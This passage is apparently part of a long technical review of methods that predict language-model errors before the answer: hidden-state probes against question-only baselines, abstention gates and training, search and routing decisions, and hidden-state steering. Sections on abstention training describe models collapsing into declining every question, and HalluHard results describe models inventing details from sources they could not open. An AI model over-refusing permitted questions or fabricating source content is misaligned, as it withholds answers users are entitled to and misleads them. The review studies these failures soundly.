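| HotpotQA, no comparisons | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
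| Explain, familiar subjects | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.07 |

Without the shortcuts, the probes do worse, but on the three short-answer sets the encoder loses even more, so the difference between them grows, doubling on ParaRel. The hidden states therefore contain something useful that the encoder's output lacks, though much less than an AUROC of 0.89 suggests. On Explain, the difference instead falls by half on new subjects, so there is less reason to trust probes that predict errors in long answers. A larger model doesn't avoid the problem, since for Llama 3 70B on ParaRel, the probe fell from 0.90 to 0.69 on new subjects, and the encoder from 0.86 to 0.53.

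The subtraction assumes that sBERT represents the question about as well as Llama does. If Llama represents difficulty better, some of the "model's share" is information about the question. The subtraction also assumes that sBERT's embeddings contain almost no information about what Llama has learned. But any encoder trained on ordinary text may represent famous names differently from obscure ones, and models tend to have learned more about famous people. In that case, the subtraction understates the model's share.

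The difference between the probe's AUROC and the sentence encoder's measures how much better the probe predicts, not how much of its signal comes from the model. It can be small because two different signals happen to give similar scores. For example, a probe that ignores the subject and detects only whether the model has recalled the fact might score 0.85, while the encoder scores 0.80 on the same questions. The formula would then attribute only 0.05 to the model, even though all of the probe's signal came from there.

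Seo, Lee and Yeo also tried a much simpler signal, which a system can read before it outputs anything. They told the model to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On new ParaRel subjects, this signal reached an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.60 without the one-word instruction and 0.70 for the probe. Combined with the probe, it reached 0.76. With an ordinary prompt, the first token is often "The" or part of a name from the question, so its probability has little to do with the answer. The researchers argue that a single confidence score can hardly encode a question's subject and must therefore reflect the model's knowledge. That is only partly convincing, because a model may be less confident about every question in a hard subject. The researchers don't apply the subtraction to this signal.

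### The year in the question

Questions about events after the training data ends give a probe an especially easy shortcut, because it may learn that a question containing "2025" usually gets a wrong answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, built a set of 784 questions called ConfabQA to separate what a model knows from the date a question asks about. It covers well-known older facts, recent events, and obscure older facts, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards. The answer, Rod Steiger, was probably in the training data, but Qwen3 1.7B confidently named another actor.

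Kazei compared a probe on Qwen's hidden states with four classifiers that used only information about the question, such as its words, length, year and subject. One classifier also used the question's category, a rough guide to difficulty. The probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers across all questions and 3.0 points more accurate on questions about older facts. On obscure older facts, it was 2.5 points less accurate. All three differences were within the variation between test splits. The probe's accuracy may also be slightly overstated, because Kazei reported the best of 29 layers.

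The result was very different for Llama 3.2 3B, whose probe beat the best question-only classifier by 21 to 25 points on two other question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA. When Kazei moved probes between the three question sets without retraining them, Llama's kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common label, while those for Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B lost most of theirs. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model changed the margin over the question-only classifiers by less than two points.

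Kazei suggests Llama's post-training as a possible cause. Meta had the model produce refusals for questions that it had answered confidently but wrongly, while the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. This training could have made the signal stronger or easier to find. But the three families differ in many other ways, and nobody has trained the same model with and without this step. Llama's margin is also less certain because a very small model, Qwen3 1.7B, graded all the answers, and because the question-only classifiers relied on word counts and simple features, which made them easier to beat than a sentence encoder.

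### Probes on another model's hidden states

A second language model is an even stronger baseline, because it can represent the question as well as the first model can. If its hidden states predict the first model's errors as well as the first model's own do, the signal may have little to do with the first model's particular knowledge. Ji and colleagues had already found a hint of this, since Mistral 7B's hidden states predicted Llama 2's errors almost as accurately as Llama 2's own.

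Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. To predict Llama's errors, for example, they gave the same questions to all three models and trained a separate probe on each model's hidden states at the last token, using labels that recorded whether Llama had answered correctly. They trained another probe on an 8-billion-parameter embedding model, using the same labels. The lead is the AUROC of the model's own probe minus that of the best probe on another model, averaged over layers. The ranges below cover three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K).

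| Model whose errors the probes predict | Facts, all questions | Facts, models disagree | Mathematics, all questions | Mathematics, models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.017 to 0.021 | 0.023 to 0.034 | −0.025 to −0.006 | −0.035 to −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.012 to 0.002 | 0.018 to 0.032 | −0.014 to −0.005 | −0.011 to 0.012 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | 0.015 to 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.000 | −0.060 to −0.004 |

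Across all the questions, only Gemma's own probes had a clear lead, and only on facts. Even that lead may not reflect special access to its own knowledge, since Gemma's hidden states also predicted the other models' errors very well.

However, a tie doesn't prove that the probes read only the question. On the factual questions, any two models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so a probe that detects whether Gemma has recalled a fact could also predict Llama's success well. To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues tested the probes on questions that one model got right and the other wrong. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because each probe could then have learned to predict the opposite of the other model's result.

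On these questions, the model's own probe led in all nine combinations of model and factual question set, by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC, and every lead was statistically significant. The paper also describes the advantage as about 5%, meaning that it closes about 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC. But even the models' own probes predicted poorly here. The published figures imply that on TriviaQA's disputed questions, Gemma's own probe scored about 0.53 and the best rival about 0.50, which is chance level.

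The test also puts the probe on Gemma's states at a disadvantage. If that probe has learned to rely on what Gemma remembers, the signal is misleading whenever Gemma is right and Llama is wrong. This may account for part of the other probe's lead. The result still implies that hidden states contain information specific to one model, but the amount is hard to estimate.

The lead appears at a depth that fits an explanation based on recall. It was close to zero in the early layers, became consistently positive at about layers 10 to 15, roughly where information about a name reaches the end of the prompt, and grew in deeper layers. When Ashuach and colleagues chose the best layer instead of averaging, and added the larger Qwen3 32B as another rival, the leads for the original three models rose to between 0.030 and 0.081. Qwen3 32B's own probe led significantly on disputed questions from HotpotQA,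 but not on those from Mintaka, whichever way they measured it.

### What a probe on a mathematics problem reads

In mathematics, a model's own states gave no consistent advantage even on disputed questions, although the predictors they were compared with faced the same handicap. A problem's difficulty is mostly visible in the problem itself, so any model that understands the problem can judge how hard it is. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) supports this explanation. Probes for problem difficulty on four models ranked problems almost identically, with a correlation of at least 0.926 for every pair of models, and surface features of the text explained about half the variation in the probes' readings. Pushing Qwen's prompt states along the difficulty direction changed the probe's readings in later layers but not how long the model reasoned, so reasoning length evidently didn't depend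 on that direction.

Lugoloobi and colleagues interpret their own results differently, concluding that models encode their own notion of difficulty. They used problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, for which students' results provide a measure of human difficulty. Linear probes predicted human difficulty with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but the models' own success rates with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. Still, a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's successes predicted its failures better than the human ratings did.

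The two conclusions are compatible if "specific" means that the problems a model gets wrong differ from those students find hard. A long but routine calculation may be hard for a teenager and easy for all the models. Human ratings would then be poor predictors of a model's failures, but another model's hidden states could still predict them well. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their probes with word counts, question length and human ratings, but not with probes on another model. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) observes that few studies predicting reasoning outcomes from hidden states control for problem difficulty.

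Comparing two answers to the same question removes the influence of the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that a signal of correctness remained in such comparisons, but its probes also read tokens the model had already generated. A probe that reads only the prompt can't tell the two answers apart, because the hidden states it reads are identical for both. It can at most predict how often the model will get the question right.

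### What the model knows and what it believes

Even a signal that comes from the model may not measure whether its answer is correct. A model's judgement of its own answer is usually right, so a probe trained to detect correctness may learn to detect that judgement instead. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated correctness from self-judgement by collecting cases where they conflict. In one, a model calculated 14 × 14 as 197 and, when asked, judged that answer correct.

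Lu tested four models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and questions about films. When a direction fitted to separate right answers from wrong ones in one subject was applied to the other, it tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected. This happened in all eight comparisons, even though the fitting used no labels for the model's opinion. These cases come from questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and Lu kept only those with confident judgements, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The probes read the last token of a finished answer, not the prompt. But a pre-generation probe could have the same weakness, since associated errors already look much like correct recall before the answer begins.

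### When the difference matters

A difficulty predictor can be enough when a system only decides where to send a question. If hard problems go to a stronger model, it doesn't matter whether the probe detected a gap in the weaker model's knowledge or recognised a type of problem that the weaker model usually fails. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes this way and matched the best single model on MATH at up to 70% lower cost. A company that uses a closed model can train a sentence encoder on past questions and graded answers instead, which requires no access to hidden states.

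This works only while new questions resemble the old ones. Suppose an electronics shop trains a predictor on questions about phones and laptops, then starts selling kitchen appliances. The predictor will still give each question about ovens a risk score, but if it has only learned which phone and laptop topics cause errors, that score will have no basis. The fall from 0.89 to 0.70 on ParaRel shows how large the loss can be. Testing the shop's predictor on more laptop questions would not reveal such a loss.

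The difference also matters when a predictor decides which questions the system declines to answer. A predictor based only on a question's subject can reduce errors by making the system decline most history questions, including the one about Lincoln. Before relying on a probe to make these decisions, a developer can train a sentence encoder on the same graded answers and compare the two on subjects left out of training. If the probe does no better there, its access to the model's hidden states adds nothing useful.

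## What can be done with a warning before the answer

When a detector predicts an error, the system can decline to answer, search for documents, send the question to a stronger model, or adjust the hidden state from which the model starts writing. The best choice depends on how often the detector is wrong and how serious a false alarm is.

### A gate on 1,000 questions

The figures in this example are illustrative. A chatbot receives 1,000 questions and would get 300 of them wrong without help. A detector flags 70% of the questions the chatbot would get wrong and 30% of those it would get right, which is 210 of each. A search corrects 60% of wrong answers but makes 10% of right ones wrong, for example by returning an outdated page.

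| Policy | Right answers | Wrong answers | Questions declined | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything from memory | 700 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Decline flagged questions | 490 | 90 | 420 | 0 |
| Search for flagged questions | 805 | 195 | 0 | 420 |
| Search for every question | 810 | 190 | 0 | 1,000 |

Declining the flagged questions cuts the error rate among the answers given from 30% to 15.5%, but it also withholds 210 right answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, declining the flagged questions and answering everything both score 400. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, answering everything scores −200 and declining scores 220.

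Running a search for each flagged question fixes 126 of the 210 errors among them but makes 21 right answers wrong. That leaves 105 errors among the flagged questions, and the 90 errors that the detector missed bring the total to 195. Searching for the other 580 questions too would fix 54 of those 90 errors but make 49 right answers wrong, so the 580 extra searches would remove a net five errors.

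Limiting search to flagged questions matters more for a better model. Suppose the chatbot would get only 100 questions wrong without search, and the other rates stay the same. Searching for every question then fixes 60 answers but spoils 90, leaving 130 errors, which is more than with no search at all. Searching only for flagged questions leaves 85. However, declining to answer flagged questions becomes less attractive, because false alarms now outnumber correct warnings by almost four to one.

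Real searches are unlikely to work equally well for flagged and unflagged questions. If the detector mostly flags questions about obscure subjects, good documents may be hardest to find for the questions it flags.

### Declining to answer

The simplest way to get a model to decline is to tell it to do so when it lacks evidence. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared this instruction with an external gate that scores how poorly an answer is supported:

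S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

A measures agreement among three sampled answers, P measures the answer's overlap with the answer to a reworded question, and C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks the answer if S is above 0.55. It acts before the user sees anything but after the model has written several drafts, so computationally it is a post-generation method. Hintsanen says it takes about 22 model calls per question, although the steps listed in the paper seem to add up to only seven.

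The main test had 50 questions in five groups of ten. In one group, the supplied text contained the answer. In the other four, the model should have declined to answer, for a different reason in each group: the text lacked the answer, two sources contradicted each other, the text was only loosely related, or the prompt demanded a confident answer without giving any evidence. The table shows the share of all 50 questions that each of three older OpenAI models either answered wrongly or answered when it should have declined.

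| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |

For the two GPT-4o models, the instruction alone eliminated these errors, but it also made each model decline one of the ten answerable questions. The gate declined none of them, but it let through seven of ten answers from each model when the sources contradicted each other. Each model had picked one source and repeated its claim consistently, using words from the text, so all three signals looked good. Even the lowest values Hintsanen reports for these answers (0.67, 0.46 and 0.26) give an S of 0.54, just under the cut-off.

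The gate was more useful on 100 TruthfulQA questions with no supplied text, where any answer, even a true one, counted as a hallucination. GPT-3.5 Turbo declined only 62 of the questions when instructed to, while the gate blocked all 100 answers. The formula makes this result likely because C is always 0 without a text. Even when the three samples agree perfectly, an answer then passes only if P is at least 0.35, and P compares wording rather than meaning. A gate this strict would also block many correct answers that the model gives from memory.

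### Training a model to decline

Developers can also train the model itself to decline to answer. R-Tuning, a 2023 method, compares a model's answers with the reference answers in a training set, then fine-tunes the model to express uncertainty about the questions it got wrong. More recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

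*TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Its training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each one relative to the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention. Under a plain right-or-wrong reward, both score −1, so both have an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-way reward, the abstention scores 0 instead. The average is then −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If the group instead contains a right answer and an abstention, the abstention has an advantage of −1. The model should therefore learn to abstain only when it has little chance of being right.

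A model trained with a reward for abstaining may learn to decline too often. *KARL* (2026) describes a collapse into abstention when the rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions are fixed. Groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions have the most influence on whether the model learns to abstain, and in these groups abstaining always has a positive advantage. Making the reward for abstaining smaller doesn't help. If an abstention earns −0.9 instead of 0, the gap between the two rewards shrinks, but so does the group's standard deviation, and the advantages are still +1 and −1. Once the model declines every time, all the rewards in a group are equal, so training has no advantage to learn from and can't reverse the collapse. *KARL* proposes a reward that takes the limits of the model's knowledge into account.

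*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports better results with fixed rewards. A moderate reward for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward controlled the balance between accuracy and errors. This need not contradict the arithmetic above, which covers only groups without a right answer. In a group with one right answer, one wrong answer and one abstention, the size of the reward affects the abstention's advantage. The results may therefore depend heavily on how often the model gets the training questions right.

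Commercial models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, June 2026) gives AA-Omniscience hallucination rates of 28% for GLM-5.2 and 86% for GPT-5.5, although GLM-5.2 was only four points behind on Artificial Analysis's overall index. Much of this difference probably comes from training. A model can achieve a low rate without refusing nearly every question. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon, with a rate of about 4%, still answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

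These rates don't measure over-refusal, because nobody knows how many of the declined questions the model would have answered correctly. A tester can find out by telling the model to guess every time, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini. Few of its extra answers were right, so most of its refusals were justified.

### Searching only when it helps

When warned that a model may answer wrongly, a system can search instead of refusing, and may then find the answer. Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, compared 35 methods of deciding when to search, using Llama 3.1 8B and a copy of Wikipedia. They used 500 questions from each of six datasets and counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. The last two columns of the table show the best of the 27 methods based on the model's uncertainty.

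| Question set | Never search | Always search | Best uncertainty gate | Searches per question with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 0.81 |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.8% | 0.96 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 66.2% | 0.28 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 0.98 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% | 0.99 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.4% | 0.99 |

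On TriviaQA, the set on which the model did best from memory, searching for every question lowered accuracy, as in the example where search harms a model that is already mostly right. With the best gate, the model searched for only 28% of the questions and scored 5.2 points higher than when it searched for all of them. On four of the other sets, the best gate skipped very few searches. The gains over always searching are slightly inflated, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose the best gate for each set by its results. With 500 questions, a difference of one or two points could be chance.

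These gates act only after the model has written a first answer without documents. The gate scores that draft, and the system searches and starts again if the draft looks doubtful. Each question therefore usually takes one model call plus another for each search, or about 1.3 calls on TriviaQA. Some gates also compare several sampled answers, and the published call counts seem to leave those samples out.

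Adaptive-RAG, one of the older systems in the comparison, decides before the model writes anything. A separate, smaller model reads the question and chooses no search, one search or several. On TriviaQA, its choice predicted whether Llama needed to search no better than chance (AUROC 0.49), and accuracy was 62.8%. It did better on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where questions require combining facts from several pages, with an AUROC of 0.71 and accuracy of 45.4%. That accuracy was eight points higher than with a single search for every question, but the system used 5.2 model calls per question. It may be easier to tell from a question's wording whether it needs several searches than whether a model remembers one fact.

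*LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) also decides when to search without using the model that will answer. It uses 27 features of the question, such as its type and how popular its subject is, and reports results comparable to other adaptive methods with much less computation. On complex questions, it did better than gates based on the model's uncertainty. A good estimate of the question's difficulty may therefore be enough to decide when to search.

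Gates trained on one question set and used on another became worse at identifying which questions the model could answer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that final accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, because the gates tended to trigger searches more often. If a gate declined questions instead of triggering searches, each additional false alarm would withhold a right answer.

### Reasoning and web search before the visible answer

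Models that reason before they answer can also search the web while reasoning. With search, models have nearly solved some tests of short factual recall. For example, GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA. Longer answers to specialist questions remain much harder. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation had an opening question and two follow-ups, and the models had to cite sources for their factual claims.

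For the first three subjects, the researchers sampled up to five claims from each answer. An automatic judge then fetched the cited source and checked that it existed and supported the claim. A claim counted as a hallucination if either check failed. For programming, the judge instead marked a whole answer as hallucinated if it used a package, function or argument that did not exist.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | With web search |
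|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Even the best model with search had a hallucination rate of about 30%, though this rate counts true claims that the cited page doesn't support as well as false ones. Better models have come out since the study appeared in February 2026. Still, search helped much less here than on SimpleQA, and each model had one subject in which its rate was slightly higher with search.

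The remaining errors were mostly in what the models claimed about their sources. On research questions, search reduced the share of Opus's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of claims still lacked support in the source. For GPT-5.2, bad references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models could find papers but often couldn't open the PDFs, so they filled in details they had not read. These errors can be harder for a reader to notice when search has found a real reference. In a check of about 120 claims, the automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of content decisions.

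More reasoning did not always help. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 28.8% at low effort, rose to 33.5% at medium effort and fell again to 25.7% at high effort. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three levels. DeepSeek's reasoning model averaged 76.8% across the four subjects, compared with 75.8% for the version that doesn't reason. Fan and colleagues point out that stronger reasoning leads to longer answers with more claims, and so more opportunities for error. But the rate is measured per claim, so the extra claims must also be more likely to be wrong, perhaps because they go into more detail.

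In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about invented artworks and papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models declined more often when the item was invented and guessed more often when it was real. This fits the finding that recognising a name can suppress a refusal even if the model knows little about what it refers to. GPT-5.2 declined considerably more often with reasoning than without, especially on obscure items. Reasoning may therefore help with the questions where a warning is most useful, although the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend.

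### Passing the question to a stronger model

A system can also keep the easy questions on a cheap model and send the rest to a better one. A typical router gives each model a score and picks the highest:

score = V · p − c

Here p is the predicted chance that the model answers correctly, c is the predicted cost, and V is the value of a right answer. Suppose V is 1 cent, the small model costs 0.02 cents per question, and the large one costs 0.2 cents. If the small model has an 80% chance of being right and the large one 95%, their scores are 0.78 and 0.75, so the router picks the small model. On a harder question, with chances of 40% and 85%, the scores are 0.38 and 0.65, so the router picks the large model.

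Lugoloobi and colleagues used a rule of this kind to choose between two small models and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. On the 30 AIME 2025 problems, the router matched the best option's 93.3% accuracy for $1.15 instead of $1.75. On GSM8K, it used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was 94.5% accurate for $0.34, while GPT-OSS-20B at high effort was 94.4% accurate for $2.40. A router can therefore save money just by sending a whole category of questions to a cheaper model when the expensive one isn't needed.

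Reasoning makes the cost of an answer hard to predict, because a model may write a few hundred tokens for one problem and many thousands for another. In *Scout Before You Route*, Milios and Pal (2026) give the prompt to a small model they call a scout, which reads it but writes nothing. For each model that might answer, they use one linear probe on the scout's hidden states to predict success and another to predict answer length.

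They tested this on nine sets of programming, mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. On eight of them, their router cost 9–33% less than a router that assumed each model's answers were all of typical length for that model, and was just as accurate. Knowing the exact length of every answer in advance would have saved 29–61%. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, the router reached 90% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy at 49% of the cost of sending every question to that model. Much of the saving disappeared when the pool had no very cheap model that could solve a good share of the problems.

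The scout never reads the hidden states of the models that answer, so these savings don't depend on detecting what a particular model knows. They also don't require the most expensive model to be the most accurate. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash was 86.2% accurate at $0.33 per 1,000 questions, while GPT-OSS-120B at high effort was 79.3% accurate at $0.90.

Both studies measure cost at a given accuracy, and their routers always return an answer. If every available model would get a question wrong, the user still gets a wrong answer. The scoring could be extended to let the router decline. If wrong answers carry a penalty, declining can be given a score of zero, since it costs almost nothing, and the router can choose it when every model's expected score is negative.

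### Adjusting the hidden state

FactCheckmate instead tries to make the same model give a better answer. When its detector predicts an error, a second small network computes a vector and adds it to the hidden state of the prompt's last token, at one layer:

h̃ = h + g(h)

Here h is the original hidden state, g is the second network and h̃ is the state from which the model continues. FactCheckmate computes a new vector for each question and applies it only once, before the model generates the first output token, whereas inference-time intervention adds the same direction at every token.

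Alnuhait and colleagues trained g to minimise the squared difference between each adjusted hidden state and a target state. If the model had answered a question wrongly, the target was its hidden state after reading the question followed by the correct answer. If it had answered correctly, the target was its existing state, so g should learn to leave that state alone. For a new question, g is not given the right answer, so it can only rely on patterns that carry over from the training questions or on knowledge already in h.

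As described, the training data may also not match what g receives in use. The training inputs seem to come from the end of the model's written answer, but in use g receives the hidden state at the end of the question. Hidden states at these two positions can differ considerably.

The system intervenes only if the detector puts the probability that the answer is right at 0.3 or less. A second version of g generates up to 30 random variations of the vector and keeps the one the detector rates highest. Detection and intervention together increased the time to generate an answer by an average of 1.2% across three models.

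Alnuhait and colleagues call the adjusted answers "34.4% more factual". For each question, GPT-4o compared the original and adjusted answers and judged which was correct, with ties allowed. The adjusted model's win rate was 34.4% higher on average, which does not mean that errors fell by 34.4%. On Natural Questions, the simpler version of g won at least 60% of comparisons for every model, but the original answers still won as many as a third in some cases. The researchers don't report how many answers were wrong before and after the intervention. They considered exact matching too crude because it gives no credit for changing "2025" to "May" when the right answer is "May 2024".

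GPT-4o's judgements agreed with the researchers' at a Cohen's kappa of 0.6, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance agreement were 50%, a kappa of 0.6 would mean that they agreed on 80% of cases. The researchers also instructed GPT-4o to favour an uncertain answer over an incorrect one. When asked who played Angela's father in the television series *Boy Meets World*, the original model named the wrong actor and the adjusted one wrote "(Unknown)", which counted as a win for the adjusted model. Abstaining may well be better for the user, but a system can do that without changing any hidden states.

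In a check on medical questions with Llama 3.1 8B, the intervention rarely harmed right answers. It altered nine of them and made two worse. But the detector missed 505 errors. Alnuhait and colleagues report that it caught another 672, though that figure may be mislabelled. The two rows of their table each add up to 681, as they would if one row counted right answers and the other wrong answers in a balanced set. In that case, the system left 672 right answers alone and caught only 176 of 681 errors.

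The most useful comparison missing for FactCheckmate is with a system that replies "Unknown" whenever the detector gives a warning. Under the judge's instructions, that reply should win every time the original answer was wrong. If FactCheckmate's adjusted answers did no better, the benefit would come from the detector, and the added vector would be unnecessary.

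## How to compare methods that act at different times

Alnuhait and colleagues did not test FactCheckmate against decoding methods such as DoLa. They argue that the two approaches "may not be directly comparable", because decoding methods assess factuality after the model has generated tokens, whereas FactCheckmate predicts the risk of an error before generation begins.

DoLa changes the scores of the candidate tokens before the model chooses one, without assessing whether anything is true. It does this for the first token of the answer as well as the later ones. FactCheckmate's intervention changes a hidden state shortly before the model chooses that first token. Both methods produce an answer, and a grader can mark two answers to the same question without knowing how the model produced either.

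The argument is stronger for FactCheckmate's detector, because DoLa issues no warnings and so has no detection accuracy to compare. But a company installs a detector to get fewer wrong answers, and once it decides what the system does after a warning, it can also count the system's right, wrong and withheld answers.

Researchers use labels such as "pre-generation" differently, so the labels alone aren't enough to compare methods. *From Illusion to Insight* (Kazlaris, Antoniou et al., 2025), a survey that sorts methods mainly by technique, counts fine-tuning with human feedback as pre-generation, although this training ends before any user types a prompt. *HaluNet* (2025) describes its risk score as an early filter, but the score uses probabilities and hidden states from the answer itself, so "early" means before a more resource-intensive check. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Lin, Huangfu et al.,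 2026) classifies methods by the source of their signal and when they intervene, then compares them on cost, latency and the model access they need.

### What early and late scores estimate

An early and a late detector do predict different things. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write them as two probabilities:

early estimate = P(c = 1 | x)

late estimate = P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ)

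Here c is 1 if the answer is right, x is the prompt, z is the model's reasoning and ŷ is its answer. In the bridge example, suppose ten samples give 1931 five times, 1932 (the right year) three times and 1935 twice. A perfect early estimate is 30% for every sample. A perfect late estimate is 100% for the three samples with 1932 and 0% for the other seven, which also averages 30%.

How much an early detector loses by not seeing the answer depends on the questions. If a model has a 30% chance of getting each question in a test right, even a perfect early detector has an AUROC of 0.5, while a perfect late one has an AUROC of 1. If the model always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong, both can reach 1. Under greedy decoding, the prompt fixes the answer, so an early detector could in principle predict the outcome exactly, but it would have to work out what the model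 is about to compute.

Finlay and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to state their confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The target for the initial confidence was the share of sampled answers that were right, and the target for the final confidence was whether the answer given was right. When they swapped the targets, the calibration error of the final confidence rose on all three sets of questions unlike the training data. For the larger model on TriviaQA, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. On mathematics problems like those in training, the smaller model did slightly better with the targets swapped.

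Their results also show why methods have to be compared on the same measure, not one method's calibration error against another's AUROC. One version of the 30B model stated its confidence only before reasoning. Its calibration error on mathematics was 0.023, almost the lowest of all, but its AUROC was 0.51. It gave nearly every problem about the same confidence, which matched its average accuracy but was useless for picking out errors.

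### How much waiting helps

Several studies trained detectors on the same questions with and without the answer. The table includes results from *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026), which tested five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The other averages are calculated from the published figures. For Miftakhova and Zaytsev, the calculation uses the better of two attention probes at each moment.

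| Study | Questions | Measure | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alnuhait and colleagues, 15 models | Natural Questions | Accuracy | 73.9% | 77.0% |
| | MMLU | Accuracy | 92.4% | 92.9% |
| | MedMCQA | Accuracy | 75.9% | 78.5% |
| | GSM8K | Accuracy | 72.5% | 72.4% |
| Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 5 models | SQuAD | AUROC | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| | Natural Questions | AUROC | 0.73 | 0.73 |
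| | HotpotQA | AUROC | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Kale, 5 models | Factual recall | AUROC | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| | Logic | AUROC | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| | Mathematics | AUROC | 0.63 | 0.67 |

A classifier that sees the written answer is usually more accurate than one that acts earlier, but seldom by much. In FactCheckmate, the largest gap on Natural Questions was for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where accuracy was 83.3% with the answer and 74.5% without it. Alnuhait and colleagues treat the later classifier's accuracy as an approximate ceiling for the early one. Yet the early classifier was more accurate in 19 of the 60 combinations of model and question set, including 10 of 15 on GSM8K.

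A classifier that sees more can always ignore the extra information, so these reversals must come from training or from small test sets. FactCheckmate also usually averages over the question and answer tokens together, which may hide what the answer adds. If a question has 20 tokens and the answer has three, the answer contributes only 13% of the average. A probe that read only the tokens stating the answer, like Orgad and colleagues' probes, might improve more when used after the answer is written.

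Miftakhova and Zaytsev report AUROC gaps of 0.5 to 10.8 points on SQuAD, on a 100-point scale, and up to 13.9 points on HotpotQA. The 0.5-point gap is between probes trained on error rates. With the better late probe for each model, the smallest gap on SQuAD is 1.8 points. With Qwen3.5 9B, the early probe led by 4.2 points on Natural Questions and tied with the late one on HotpotQA.

They explain that the gap widens with longer answers and more complex reasoning, because more of the uncertainty then arises during generation. The HotpotQA results support the claim about reasoning, but answers in all three datasets are short, so the results provide little evidence about length. Kale's results don't fit a simple rule that more reasoning widens the gap, because the gap between probes was smaller for mathematics than for factual recall. When Kale asked two frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet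 4.6, to state their confidence, the average AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.61 before answering to 0.77 afterwards.

Part of the gap comes from how researchers train early probes. Kale first trained a late probe to predict whether each answer was right, then trained an early predictor to match the late probe's output, which is a probability instead of a yes-or-no label. Once trained, the early predictor reads only the prompt. It raised the early AUROC on factual recall from 0.696 to 0.731, more than halfway to the late probe's 0.756. On mathematics, the AUROC rose less, from 0.634 to 0.652. The prompt's hidden states already contained the information behind these gains, but the ordinary early probe had not extracted it.

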